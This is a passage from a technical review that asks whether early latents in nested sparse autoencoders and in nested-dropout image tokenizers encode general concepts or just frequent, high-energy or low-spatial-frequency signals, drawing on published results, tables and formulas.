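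For each latent, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most. For each pair of these photographs, they found the closest common ancestor in the tree, then averaged the ancestors' depths over all the pairs. A latent whose photographs come from different classes of the same phylum, for example, has a depth of about 2. They also calculated a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the latent.

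| Block | Latents in block | Average depth | Average monosemanticity | Highest monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 290 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1,177 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with dictionary level, which suggests that the dictionary's hierarchy can align with a human one. The trend is in the direction the generality claim predicts, but it isn't steady, because the first block is deeper than the second. With five blocks and one neighbouring pair out of order, the rank correlation is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least this high, so the probability of such a result by chance is about 4%.

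The differences are also small. Together, the first 16 latents have an average depth of 3.0, about one step shallower than the last block, and the observed averages range only from 2.92 to 4.06. The range would be much wider if each block held the matching level of the tree. Photographs spread across a kingdom would mostly differ in phylum or class, giving depths of 1 or 2, while any pair from the same family would have a depth of at least 5. The later latents are somewhat more specific on average, but the blocks don't correspond to the levels their sizes were meant to match.

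The first block's average depends on only three latents, so one unusual latent could account for the reversal. The reversal could also come from judging each latent by only the 16 photographs that activate it most strongly. An "animal" latent that fires on many kinds of animal, but most strongly on ducks, would be ranked as narrow if all 16 photographs showed ducks. Pach and colleagues don't report the spread within each block or the depth for randomly grouped latents, and they don't compare latents that fire equally often.

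The monosemanticity scores rise steadily from block to block, but they are harder to interpret as generality. In a test, 71 people saw the top images for two latents and chose the set that looked more focused on a single thing. The majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time. A low score therefore indicates a lack of focus, which could mean that the latent covers a broad category or that it responds to unrelated things. The individual units of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, score only about 0.01 before any SAE is applied. Pach and colleagues attribute such low scores to units that fire for objects as different as cellphones and rulers, which does not suggest a general concept.

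*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares DINOv2's features with the ImageNet hierarchy and finds hierarchical structure in later layers. This finding is about the network's layers and has no bearing on the order of latents in a dictionary.

### Hierarchies that don't depend on rank

A dictionary can also contain a hierarchy whose parents are not in its early blocks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in six kinds of SAE trained on image representations. For five of these, they ignored the latents' positions and used their activations. They counted one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was active, giving more weight to cases where the child's activation was stronger. They then removed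 small isolated groups and latents with too many children.

Grandien and colleagues scored the resulting hierarchies in several ways, including how often a parent had a lower monosemanticity score than its child. The ordinary SAE did well on this measure. The size-nested SAE, the kind Bussmann and colleagues designed, scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues conclude that it mostly learned abstract features, without a clear difference in abstractness between parents and children.

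| SAE trained on CLIP | What the nesting varies | Share of latents in the hierarchy | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | nothing | 35% | 3.7 |
| Size-nested | number of latents available | 16% | 3.0 |
| Sparsity-nested | number of latents active | 54% | 5.7 |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and the broad pattern was the same for two other image encoders. They count against the idea that nesting by size is what places general concepts above specific ones. But the evidence is limited because the abstractness score still can't distinguish a broad concept from a jumble. Grandien and colleagues also didn't check whether the parents they found were in earlier blocks than their children.

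The deepest hierarchy came from the sparsity-nested SAE, designed by Vladimir Zaigrajew and colleagues and also called a Matryoshka SAE. Its loss sums reconstruction errors over several limits on the number of active latents, from the 64 largest activations to all 6,144. Any latent can be used at any limit if its activation is large enough. Shuffling the latents leaves the loss unchanged, so their positions have no meaning and the generality claim doesn't apply. Testing the claim on a "Matryoshka" dictionary therefore requires first checking which kind it is.

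The hierarchies of the sparsity-nested SAE also show how co-activation differs from the is-a relation. One group places chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, although an egg isn't a kind of chicken. The same bird group includes angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. Another group has a "pool" latent with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. CLIP learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for all three. The latent covers many cases and has sensible children, but no taxonomy of objects would contain it.

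One of the SAEs had a hierarchy built into its architecture, with each high-level parent latent leading to a group of 16 lower-level children. Parents and children fired together reliably, as the design requires, but the children often were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Building a hierarchy into a dictionary therefore doesn't ensure that its concepts will run from general to specific.

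Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, which they call soft absorption, that the Gemma tests would not detect. Sometimes the parent and child latents are both active, but the parent's activation is weaker when the child's is stronger. This occurs in nested SAEs too. At an absorption rate of 0.05, a parent latent is rarely inactive when it should be active, but its activation may still not reliably indicate how strongly the general concept is present.

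### Early latents as mixtures

Even when a parent concept comes early, hedging may mix some of its child concepts into its latent. Chanin and colleagues argue that the early levels of a nested SAE are especially prone to hedging because each has to reconstruct the input alone and so behaves like a narrow SAE. In their account, nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, they relied on the idea that a concept mixed into an existing latent should no longer be mixed in once it has its own latent. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training the original dictionary without the new latents. They then compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' directions, subtracting what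 64 random directions would have given. They used decoder directions because absorption changes a parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. The first block in Bussmann and colleagues' main dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe. The hedging measurements come from separate, non-nested dictionaries, so they are only a guide to what happens inside a nested one.

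For example, when Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to fire on web-page code that loads style sheets. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The "rel" latent had apparently encoded part of the attribute's most common use, loading style sheets.

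Nabeshima found the same kind of mixing in a nested dictionary, using a planted tree. The parent latents pointed slightly towards their children and activated somewhat more strongly when a child was present. The mixing remained when every batch included every possible prefix, so random prefix sampling can't have caused it. Nabeshima suggests that the short prefixes cause the mixing, since it lowers their error. Each child latent would then have to cancel the part of the parent latent that belongs to its siblings, which would explain why the child latents pointed slightly away from one another.

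Hedging could easily mislead a researcher who labels early latents by their strongest examples. An "animal" latent that has mixed in "dog" is most active on dogs, as in the earlier calculation, so its 16 strongest examples would all be dogs even though it fires on every animal. Early latents could therefore look more specific than they are. This may have contributed to the surprisingly high depth of the first block in the iNaturalist test, though nobody has checked.

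As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the shorter prefixes less weight, which roughly balanced absorption against hedging in their toy dictionary. They tried this on Gemma-2-2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each shorter prefix had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next longer one. A fraction of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and a fraction of 1 gives a standard nested one.

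Chanin and colleagues trained ten dictionaries for each setting. A fraction of about 0.75 worked best on three kinds of test, beating both the ordinary and the standard nested SAE at detecting concepts with a few latents, keeping a concept in one latent, and removing one concept without disturbing others. Absorption also stayed low. A higher fraction did better on a test of removing a misleading association, such as the one between nurses and women. They couldn't explain this, but it agrees with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that smaller weights on short prefixes hurt performance on the same test.

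A fraction of 0.75 also weakens the pressure that orders the blocks. The five weights become 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, so the first block's cumulative weight is about three times the last block's, instead of five times as in the standard version. The order should remain, but with a smaller gap between the earliest latents and the rest. These tests also don't show whether the order runs from general to specific. Chanin and colleagues included a test on parts of speech because they expected these general concepts to appear in the earliest levels, but the score measures only how well a single latent detects "noun" or "verb", not which level the latent came from.

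## Telling general latents from latents that merely fire often

Early latents in a nested dictionary fire far more often than late ones, and researchers have measured this difference more directly than anything else about the latents' order. On the frequency reading, training puts the most active latents first, and some of them look general only because broad concepts occur often.

Bussmann and colleagues report averages of 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32 active latents per token for the five prefixes of their 36,864-latent dictionary. Dividing the increase from one prefix to the next by the number of latents added gives the average firing rate of those added latents.

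| Block | Latents in block | Active per token | Share of tokens on which an average latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 2,304 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 9,216 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 18,432 | 3 | 0.016% |

The first block has 6% of the latents and accounts for 69% of the activations. Its average latent fires nearly 60 times as often as one in the last block. The figures in the lower rows are approximate, because the published counts are rounded to whole numbers and a difference of 2 could be anywhere from 1 to 3. But a plot of firing rate against index shows the blocks as separate steps. The latents are in their training order, so re-sorting can't have produced the steps.

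David Chanin designed a set of public dictionaries that cover every layer of three Gemma models. Each has 32,768 latents, with nested prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Chanin made the first two prefixes shorter than the model's activation vector so that the most frequent features would be easy to study. He expected the most frequent concepts to be in the first 128 latents, the next most frequent in the following 384, and so on. His example from the first 128 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, is a noisy detector of prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, such as "of", "in" and "because".

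The earlier theoretical calculation for a single latent also supports an explanation based on frequency, or more precisely energy. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, considers the same case and notes that equating the best direction with the parent concept requires a further assumption about the data or the optimiser. *SAE++* (2026), which studies visual concepts, likewise distinguishes how well a prefix reconstructs the input from how well it matches the meanings intended for its level, and defines a separate measure of mismatch with those meanings.

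Descriptions of nested dictionaries often conflate generality with frequency. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes early latents as capturing "broad, high-frequency features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) attributes "coarse, broadly reused latents" to the smaller widths of nested dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2, a public suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. For language models, the block-by-block measurements above support only the claims about how often latents are used ("high-frequency", "broadly reused"), not the claims about what they mean ("broad", "coarse").

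### Why an early place raises the firing rate

Part of the difference between blocks comes from the loss, because early latents contribute to more of its terms but use no more of the sparsity budget than later ones.

Suppose there are five prefixes and only one more latent can fire on a token, either one from the first block or one from the last. The early latent would lower each of the five errors by 1, while the late one would lower only the error of the full reconstruction, by 4. The total loss would fall by 5 with the early latent and by 4 with the late one, so training favours the early latent even though the late one would improve the full reconstruction more. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the higher firing rates of early latents to their use in several loss terms.

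The first block also has to reconstruct every token by itself, so training can favor early latents that fire widely, for example through hedging, even when the data contain no broad concepts.

A latent's firing rate is thus partly a result of its rank, so the table above is weaker evidence for the frequency reading, in which frequent concepts come first. To test that reading, a researcher has to count how often the concept appears in the text, not how often the latent fires.

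But nesting doesn't create the whole imbalance. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of latents in ordinary SAEs already follows a power law, in which a few latents matter a great deal and most matter very little. To see how much nesting adds, one could count how many of the 32 activations come from the 2,304 most active latents of an ordinary dictionary with the same size and budget. If the count were also about 22, nesting would only have ordered the latents, without adding to the imbalance.

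### Latents that fire often without being general

Some latents in ordinary dictionaries fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call these latents dense and test whether they are artifacts of training. From the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B, they removed all the directions that a dictionary's dense latents covered, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

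Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be above or below a midpoint. This helps explain why dense latents fire so often, since a quantity such as the distance from the start of a sentence has a value at every token, whereas a concept such as "dog" is absent from most text.

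Sun and colleagues identify six classes. The last column below applies the measures of generality from earlier in the report.

| Class | What the latents follow | Is it a general concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text | Broad by set inclusion, since "near the start" includes "first word", but with no place in a taxonomy of things |
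| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Very wide range of contexts, but no fixed set of cases to include anything |
| Nullspace | For some of them, how uncertain the model is about the next token | No, because it describes the model's state and not the input |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Broad by set inclusion, but only about spelling |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Yes by set inclusion, within a taxonomy of grammar |
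| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | No known concept; fits the variance reading |

The meaningful-word latents have the best claim to generality, and Chanin's preposition detector is similar. But grammatical category predicts their firing only moderately well, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their generality is also grammatical, while most people who say that early units hold general concepts mean concepts such as "animal".

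The alphabet latents show that a latent can fire often without being abstract. One latent for next tokens that begin with "c" fires on 14% of tokens, and one for next tokens that begin with "cu" fires on 0.6%. The first property is more common because every token that begins with "cu" also begins with "c", but neither property is abstract. The latent for "u" fires on 11% of tokens, although far fewer than 11% of English words begin with "u", which is another reason not to treat a latent's firing rate as the frequency of its concept.

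A measure based on the range of contexts a latent fires in would be most misleading for context-binding latents. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test for a causal role, Sun and colleagues added each latent's direction to the model's activations while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which of the pair's activating passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most responsive pairs, it found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent may work as a slot for whatever the text is currently about, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it represents some general property that people find hard to name.

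The frequency and energy readings make their clearest prediction about the nullspace latents. These latents lie in directions that carry much of the activation vector's length but have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of them changes how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At layer 25, nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents, and the alphabet class makes up another 20%. Reconstruction loss depends on squared length, not on meaning, so it should place the nullspace directions early in a nested dictionary.

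That step is still an inference, because the dictionaries in the study were not nested. Sun and colleagues also explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a nested dictionary. It lists 58 latents that respond to the word "the" in layer 12 of a public nested dictionary. The paper doesn't name the dictionary there, but it is apparently one of Chanin's, which the paper uses elsewhere. If so, the 58 latents divide among the blocks as follows.

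| Block | Latents in block | Latents for "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 |
| 2 | 384 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,536 | 0 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 2 |
| 5 | 24,576 | 53 |

"The" is a very narrow category because it is a single word, but it is also the most common word in English. The first 128 latents include one for it, as the frequency reading predicts. The 53 latents in the last block may respond to "the" in particular settings. If so, the order within this branch also runs from broad to narrow.

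The same paper lists other latents from Chanin's dictionary with automatically generated descriptions. The latents for court case citations (index 1,042) and the personnel of music bands (1,897) are in the third block, while those for clothing (29,818) and methods of transport (28,847) are in the last. Clothing and transport are much broader categories, but case citations are common in the training text because it includes a large collection of court opinions. These examples are weak evidence that early latents encode frequent concepts rather than general ones, because Bhalla and colleagues chose the latents for a different experiment and the dictionary may have an earlier clothing latent that they didn't list.

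### Adding a loss for content that persists

Bhalla and colleagues wanted the first part of a dictionary to hold high-level content, and they added a second loss to get it. They reason that the subject of a passage stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes with every word. Their temporal SAE has one short prefix, containing the first 20% of about 16,000 latents, and the usual nested reconstruction loss. To this they add a contrastive term on the activations $z$ of the first part:

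$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $t$ and $t-1$ are neighbouring tokens, and $i$ and $j$ index the $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens in a batch. The term is low when a token's early latents resemble those of the token before it and differ from those in other pairs. The full loss adds the same comparison in the other direction.

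For comparison, Bhalla and colleagues trained a nested dictionary with the same 20% split but no temporal loss. They then trained small classifiers on the latents to predict a token's part of speech, the exam question it came from, and that question's subject. The plain nested dictionary held most of its part-of-speech information in the first part, and both its parts did worse on the other two tasks. In the temporal dictionary, the first part held more of the information about subject and question, while part-of-speech information was spread evenly over both parts.

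They also measured how much the latents fluctuate from token to token in four ways, with lower values meaning smoother activations.

| Measure | Nested only: first 20% / rest | With temporal loss: first 20% / rest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest jump between neighbouring tokens | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Fourier | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.91 |
| Wavelet | 7.94 / 9.17 | 3.85 / 13.96 |
| Multiscale | 5.87 / 4.99 | 3.17 / 8.21 |

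With nesting alone, the first part was smoother on two measures and rougher on the other two. Adding the temporal loss made it smoother on all four. In this setting, nesting alone did not reliably put persistent content in the first part. The plain nested dictionary is the only nested comparison without a temporal loss, because the paper's "No Contrastive" ablation replaces the contrastive term with a simpler penalty on changes between tokens.

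The result is weaker evidence against the generality reading than it may seem. In the plain nested dictionary, the first part contributed more than the later part on all three tasks, so it also held more of the subject information. Because the first part was more informative about everything, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the results for embedding prefixes. And if "noun" is a general concept, as set inclusion implies, finding parts of speech in the first part supports the generality reading. A single boundary after more than 3,000 latents also creates less pressure than the five prefixes Bussmann and colleagues used.

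A latent can also persist without being general. A latent for plant biology stays active through a whole passage but covers a narrow subject, and identifying one particular exam question is a very specific task. The first part of the temporal dictionary includes latents for highway routes and for words related to "Colorado or colon", while the latents for psychological concepts and for the concept of life are in the later part.

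### Frequency as a component of generality

Someone who defends the generality reading can accept all the firing rates and reply that frequent firing is how generality shows up in data. A general concept covers every instance of the concepts beneath it, so it must be at least as frequent as any of them, and Resnik's information content even uses frequency to measure abstraction. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether "animal" comes before "dog" because it is more general or because it is more frequent, since its wider coverage makes it both.

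The reply is right about pairs on one branch, which limits what several experiments can show. In one toy model by Chanin and colleagues, for example, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and each of its three children on 15% of those, or 3.75% of all inputs. The parent is both more general and more frequent by construction. They also started training from the correct solution, with the parent already first, so the model can show how a parent latent changes but not how it came to be first.

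But the reply doesn't help with "the", with nullspace latents or with case citations, because it says nothing about concepts on different branches. It also doesn't make the two readings equivalent, because generality can be measured without counting any text. *Improving Correlation with Human Judgments by Integrating Semantic Similarity with Second--Order Vectors* (2016), which compares medical terms, describes such a measure, by Sánchez and colleagues, called intrinsic information content. It uses only the shape of the taxonomy:

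$$IC(c) = -\log_2 \frac{\dfrac{\text{leaves}(c)}{\text{subsumers}(c)} + 1}{\text{max\_leaves} + 1}$$

Here leaves($c$) is the number of end points below the concept, subsumers($c$) is the number of concepts on the path up to the root, counting $c$ itself, and max_leaves is the number of end points in the whole taxonomy. As before, a lower value means a more general concept. In the small animal taxonomy used earlier, which has three end points, "reptile" scores 1.42 and "dog" 1.58, so "reptile" is slightly more general. Counting occurrences gave the opposite order, with 4.00 for "reptile" and 1.00 for "dog".

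### Observations that would divide the readings

The two readings predict different orders for pairs like "reptile" and "dog", where the broader concept is rarer. If broad but rare concepts tend to be in earlier blocks than narrow but common ones, frequency can't explain the order. If the common ones come first, the generality reading holds only within branches, where frequency predicts the same order. The comparison would also have to account for how strongly each concept activates, since a reconstruction loss favors high-energy concepts, and energy depends on strength as well as frequency.

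Changing the dictionary's training text would be a more direct test. A researcher could train two nested dictionaries on activations from the same language model, one using ordinary text and the other using text with many more passages about reptiles. The taxonomy would stay the same, and the model would represent each concept about as strongly in both cases. If the "reptile" latent appeared in an earlier block of the second dictionary, the cause would be its higher frequency.

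Researchers can make the same intervention on artificial data, where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) lets them set how often each feature occurs, and nested SAEs recovered the true features best on its data, despite poor reconstruction. But its published test of frequency scales all the probabilities together, which leaves their order unchanged. Raising the probability of one branch while lowering that of another would show whether features move between blocks as their frequency changes.

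The public dictionaries already allow a check that takes less work. Chanin's first block has only 128 latents at each layer, so one person could examine them by hand and compare them with the six dense classes. If most of them tracked position, next letters or the model's uncertainty, the first units would be frequent without being general concepts in any useful sense. If most were broad categories of meaning, defenders of the frequency reading would have to explain why equally common signals without such meaning came later.

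## Testing image codes: whether early units hold object categories or low spatial frequencies

The early units of an image code may hold low spatial frequencies, the blurred layout of light and dark, rather than general concepts. These are hard to tell apart because a blurred photograph often shows enough to distinguish a ship from a dog but not a spaniel from a terrier. If a prefix is enough to identify the broad category but not the breed, it could hold either.

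### Why squared pixel error favours blur

A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency (the number of cycles across the image), a direction, a strength, and a phase, which sets where the light and dark bands fall. A wave's power is the square of its strength. In photographs of natural scenes, power falls roughly as one over the square of the frequency, so a wave with 2 cycles has about 16 times the power of one with 8.

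If the statistics of the images are the same everywhere in the frame, the principal components are these waves, and the variance of each component is its power. A linear nested code trained on squared error ranks its units by variance, so on such images it would put the lowest frequencies first. Real photographs only approximate this condition, since the sky is usually at the top.

High frequencies make up for some of their weakness in numbers. The number of waves near frequency $f$ grows in proportion to $f$, so each doubling of the frequency adds the same amount of variance:

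$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{1}{u^2}\; 2\pi u \; du = 2\pi \ln 2$$

An image 256 pixels wide has seven doublings of frequency between 1 and 128 cycles. The waves below 8 cycles cover three of these doublings and hold about 43% of the variance, but they make up only about 200 of the 51,000 waves. A linear code with 200 units would therefore use nearly all of them for a picture about as sharp as a thumbnail 16 pixels wide. Its first unit might encode only that the top of the image is brighter than the bottom. This describes the whole picture but doesn't identify an object category. It would still help a classifier a little, because a bright top is more common outdoors.

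Squared error also favours blur when the decoder is nonlinear. Suppose a prefix records that an animal is striped but not where the stripes fall, so each pixel is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the decoder outputs grey (0), the squared error is 1 at every pixel. If it outputs stripes in a guessed position, the error at each pixel is 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. Grey gives the lower error even though the prefix records the stripes, so a blurred reconstruction doesn't prove that the prefix holds only low frequencies.

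### What each tokenizer rewards

An image tokenizer is an autoencoder whose code is a short list of units called tokens. Three tokenizers from 2025 use nested dropout to order the tokens: Semanticist, from *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues); *FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues); and *One-D-Piece* (Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues). *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş, 2026) compared two ways of forming the tokens.

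| Tokenizer | Decoder | What the main loss measures | Alignment with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semanticist | Diffusion | Error in estimating the noise added to an image | Yes |
| FlexTok | Rectified flow | Error in estimating the path from image to noise | Yes |
| One-D-Piece | Single pass | Squared, perceptual and adversarial error | No |
| Schenkel and colleagues | Single pass | Squared, perceptual and adversarial error | With and without |

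A diffusion decoder starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the tokens, and a rectified flow decoder works similarly. Both can add plausible detail that the tokens don't specify. A perceptual loss compares the features a pretrained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction, and an adversarial loss penalises reconstructions that a second network can distinguish from real photographs.

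Alignment adds a loss called REPA that pushes the decoder's internal features towards those of DINOv2, the image model mentioned earlier. DINOv2's features are good for recognising objects, so a prefix that identifies the object makes this loss easier to lower. If a category appears early in an aligned tokenizer, that may therefore be partly because the designers rewarded it.

### A natural spectrum can come from the decoder

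Wen and colleagues tried to separate meaning from frequency by measuring the spectrum of reconstructions. They took the Fourier transform of an image and averaged the power over rings of equal frequency to get a single curve. They then compared the original's curve with the curve of a reconstruction from the first $k$ tokens.

In TiTok, an earlier tokenizer without nesting, reconstructions from few tokens had the wrong spectrum and no recognisable content. With more tokens, the spectrum moved towards the original image's, and the object became recognisable between half and three quarters of the way through the code. Wen and colleagues call this semantic-spectrum coupling, because the same tokens add both the content and the missing frequencies. Semanticist's reconstructions, by contrast, matched the original's spectrum with only a quarter of the tokens.

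They credit the diffusion decoder. Added noise hides fine detail before it hides the overall layout, so a network that removes noise restores low frequencies before high ones. The decoder can therefore supply a natural spectrum, which should leave the tokens available to encode content.

However, a matching spectrum is only weak evidence about what the tokens carry. The spectrum leaves out phase, so two photographs can have the same spectrum and completely different layouts. A decoder that has learned what photographs look like should also produce a natural spectrum when it receives no tokens. The first tokens could still hold the blurred layout while the decoder generates the detail.

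A comparison that includes phase would be more informative. Let $X(q)$ and $Y(q)$ be the Fourier coefficients of the original and the reconstruction for wave $q$. For each ring of frequency $f$, one can calculate

$$c(f) = \frac{\mathrm{Re} \sum_{|q| = f} Y(q)\, X(q)^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum_{|q| = f} |X(q)|^2 \;\sum_{|q| = f} |Y(q)|^2}}$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the reconstruction has the right waves in the right places and near 0 if its waves are unrelated to the original's. A prefix that holds only a blur would score high at low frequencies and near zero at high ones, even if the two power curves coincide. A prefix that holds only a category would score low almost everywhere, apart from the layout that members of the category tend to share.

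The comparison with TiTok also doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. TiTok was never trained on shortened codes, so filling the missing places with an average token gives its decoder an unfamiliar input. Semanticist also differs from TiTok in nesting, alignment, and the use of continuous tokens instead of entries from a fixed list. Wen and colleagues' ablations vary the alignment, decoder size and token width, but all keep the diffusion decoder.

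### When the object category becomes readable

A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the tokens while the encoder stays fixed, measures category information more directly. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes peaked at 63.5% with a small number of tokens and gradually fell as more were added. They conclude that Semanticist stores the object category in its first few tokens and adds details of the scene later.

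For FlexTok, Bachmann and colleagues found the opposite trend: accuracy rose to 64.6% as they added tokens. They joined the tokens end to end before classifying them, and they point out that a linear classifier can ignore any tokens that don't help. Adding tokens therefore can't remove information about the category, so the fall in Semanticist's accuracy more likely comes from overfitting or from how the probe combines the tokens. Wen and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, since CLIP recognised the objects in Semanticist's reconstructions more accurately as the number of tokens grew.

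Both probes use narrow classes, so they can't show whether broad categories come before narrow ones. Pach and colleagues' iNaturalist test at least compared blocks with levels of a taxonomy.

FlexTok's generated images come closer to showing a change from general to specific. Bachmann and colleagues trained a second model to produce the tokens in order from a class name or a text prompt, then decoded the first few. Agreement with the class name levelled off at about 32 tokens, while agreement with text prompts kept improving up to 256. One prompt was for a corgi's head depicted as an exploding nebula. The first two tokens were enough to produce an artistic picture of a dog, and later tokens added the breed and the nebula.

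The generality reading and the low-frequency reading both predict the order in this example, from "dog" to "corgi". The low-frequency reading predicts it because a decoder that receives a dog-shaped blur will probably fill it in as some kind of dog. The researchers also selected this example.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to test whether early tokens hold object categories or low spatial frequencies. They decoded the same tokens ten times with different random noise and measured how much the images varied. For "a red apple" the variation disappeared after a few tokens, while for a detailed prompt it lasted much longer. Features shared by all ten images come from the tokens or from the decoder's general tendencies, while the decoder adds the details that vary. If a two-token prefix produced ten dogs of different breeds in different poses and places, it would hold something like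 the concept of a dog. If it produced ten different objects with the same arrangement of light and dark, that would suggest it holds low spatial frequencies.

Wen and colleagues also showed people two images very briefly and asked which was closer to an original photograph. One image came from Semanticist's first two tokens, and the other was generated from a written caption of the photograph. Participants chose each about equally often, which Wen and colleagues take as evidence that two tokens capture the global meaning about as well as a caption does. But a caption doesn't specify the exact layout, and people pick up coarse layout at a glance. The images could have tied because the token image matched the photograph's layout better while the caption image matched its objects better.

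### Background first

One-D-Piece provides the clearest evidence that a first token can describe something other than the object. Miwa and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by their first token and found that photographs in the same group looked alike overall, especially in their backgrounds. When they replaced a photograph's first token, the background of the reconstruction changed, most visibly when they kept few tokens.

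One-D-Piece also replaced each token in turn with a random one and measured the average change in the pixels. The early tokens caused by far the largest changes and affected the whole image, while many middle and later tokens affected one region, and the last tokens had almost no effect. In TiTok, the most influential tokens were scattered through the sequence. One-D-Piece uses TiTok's architecture and training settings, so nesting is the likely reason that the influential tokens moved to the front, although the two models' codes also differ in length.

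This measure favours backgrounds, because replacing a token that controls a large area of grass changes more pixels than replacing one that turns a spaniel into a terrier. The grouping doesn't depend on pixel differences, but Miwa and colleagues show it only in example images. Backgrounds also differ from low spatial frequencies. "Underwater" and "indoors" are broad categories of scene, so a first token that encodes them could be general, though not in a taxonomy of objects.

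Linear probes scored 35.9% to 38.9% on One-D-Piece, depending on model size, and 27.6% to 34.9% on TiTok models. Miwa and colleagues gave the probe the whole code, so these scores don't show what the early units hold.

A position can also specialise without any nesting. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to sort photographs by properties such as lighting, then compared their codes in a TiTok model with 32 tokens. For a given property, only a few positions differed much between the groups. Copying the token at one of these positions from another photograph transferred background blur, lighting or image quality, but transferred an animal's pose only sometimes. Image quality here includes sharpness, so one token can control part of the whole image's spatial-frequency spectrum. A "lighting token" in a nested code is therefore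 evidence about rank only if such tokens consistently appear early.

### Changing one thing at a time

If changing the loss changes what the same nesting puts first, the order depends on the loss, and generality can't explain the order in every case. This seems to happen with One-D-Piece, whose early tokens encode backgrounds, and FlexTok, whose early tokens encode dogs, but the two tokenizers differ in decoder, loss, alignment and choice of prefix lengths. Experiments that change a single factor are more reliable.

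Bachmann and colleagues changed the decoder and its loss in tokenizers without nesting. On a grid of tokens, replacing a squared-error decoder with a flow decoder raised the average pixel error from 0.059 to 0.083 but lowered rFID from 51.3 to 32.9. rFID measures how far the statistics of the reconstructions are from those of real images. This trade-off is expected from the striped animal example, since sharp guesses look more realistic but increase pixel error. Adding alignment to a code without a grid cut rFID from 23.3 to 6.0 with little change in pixel error. Because these codes aren't nested, the results show what each loss rewards in the whole code, but not which information it would put in the first units.

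Their nested experiments kept the loss fixed and changed how often training used each prefix length. The uniform schedule sampled lengths uniformly from 1 to 256. A second schedule sampled from the nine powers of two in that range, and a third sampled a length uniformly and rounded it up to a power of two. The training shares below follow from these rules. DreamSim measures how different two images look to people. Lower is better for all three scores.

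| Schedule | Tokens kept | Share of training samples | Pixel error | DreamSim | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 0.4% | 0.268 | 0.522 | 19.97 |
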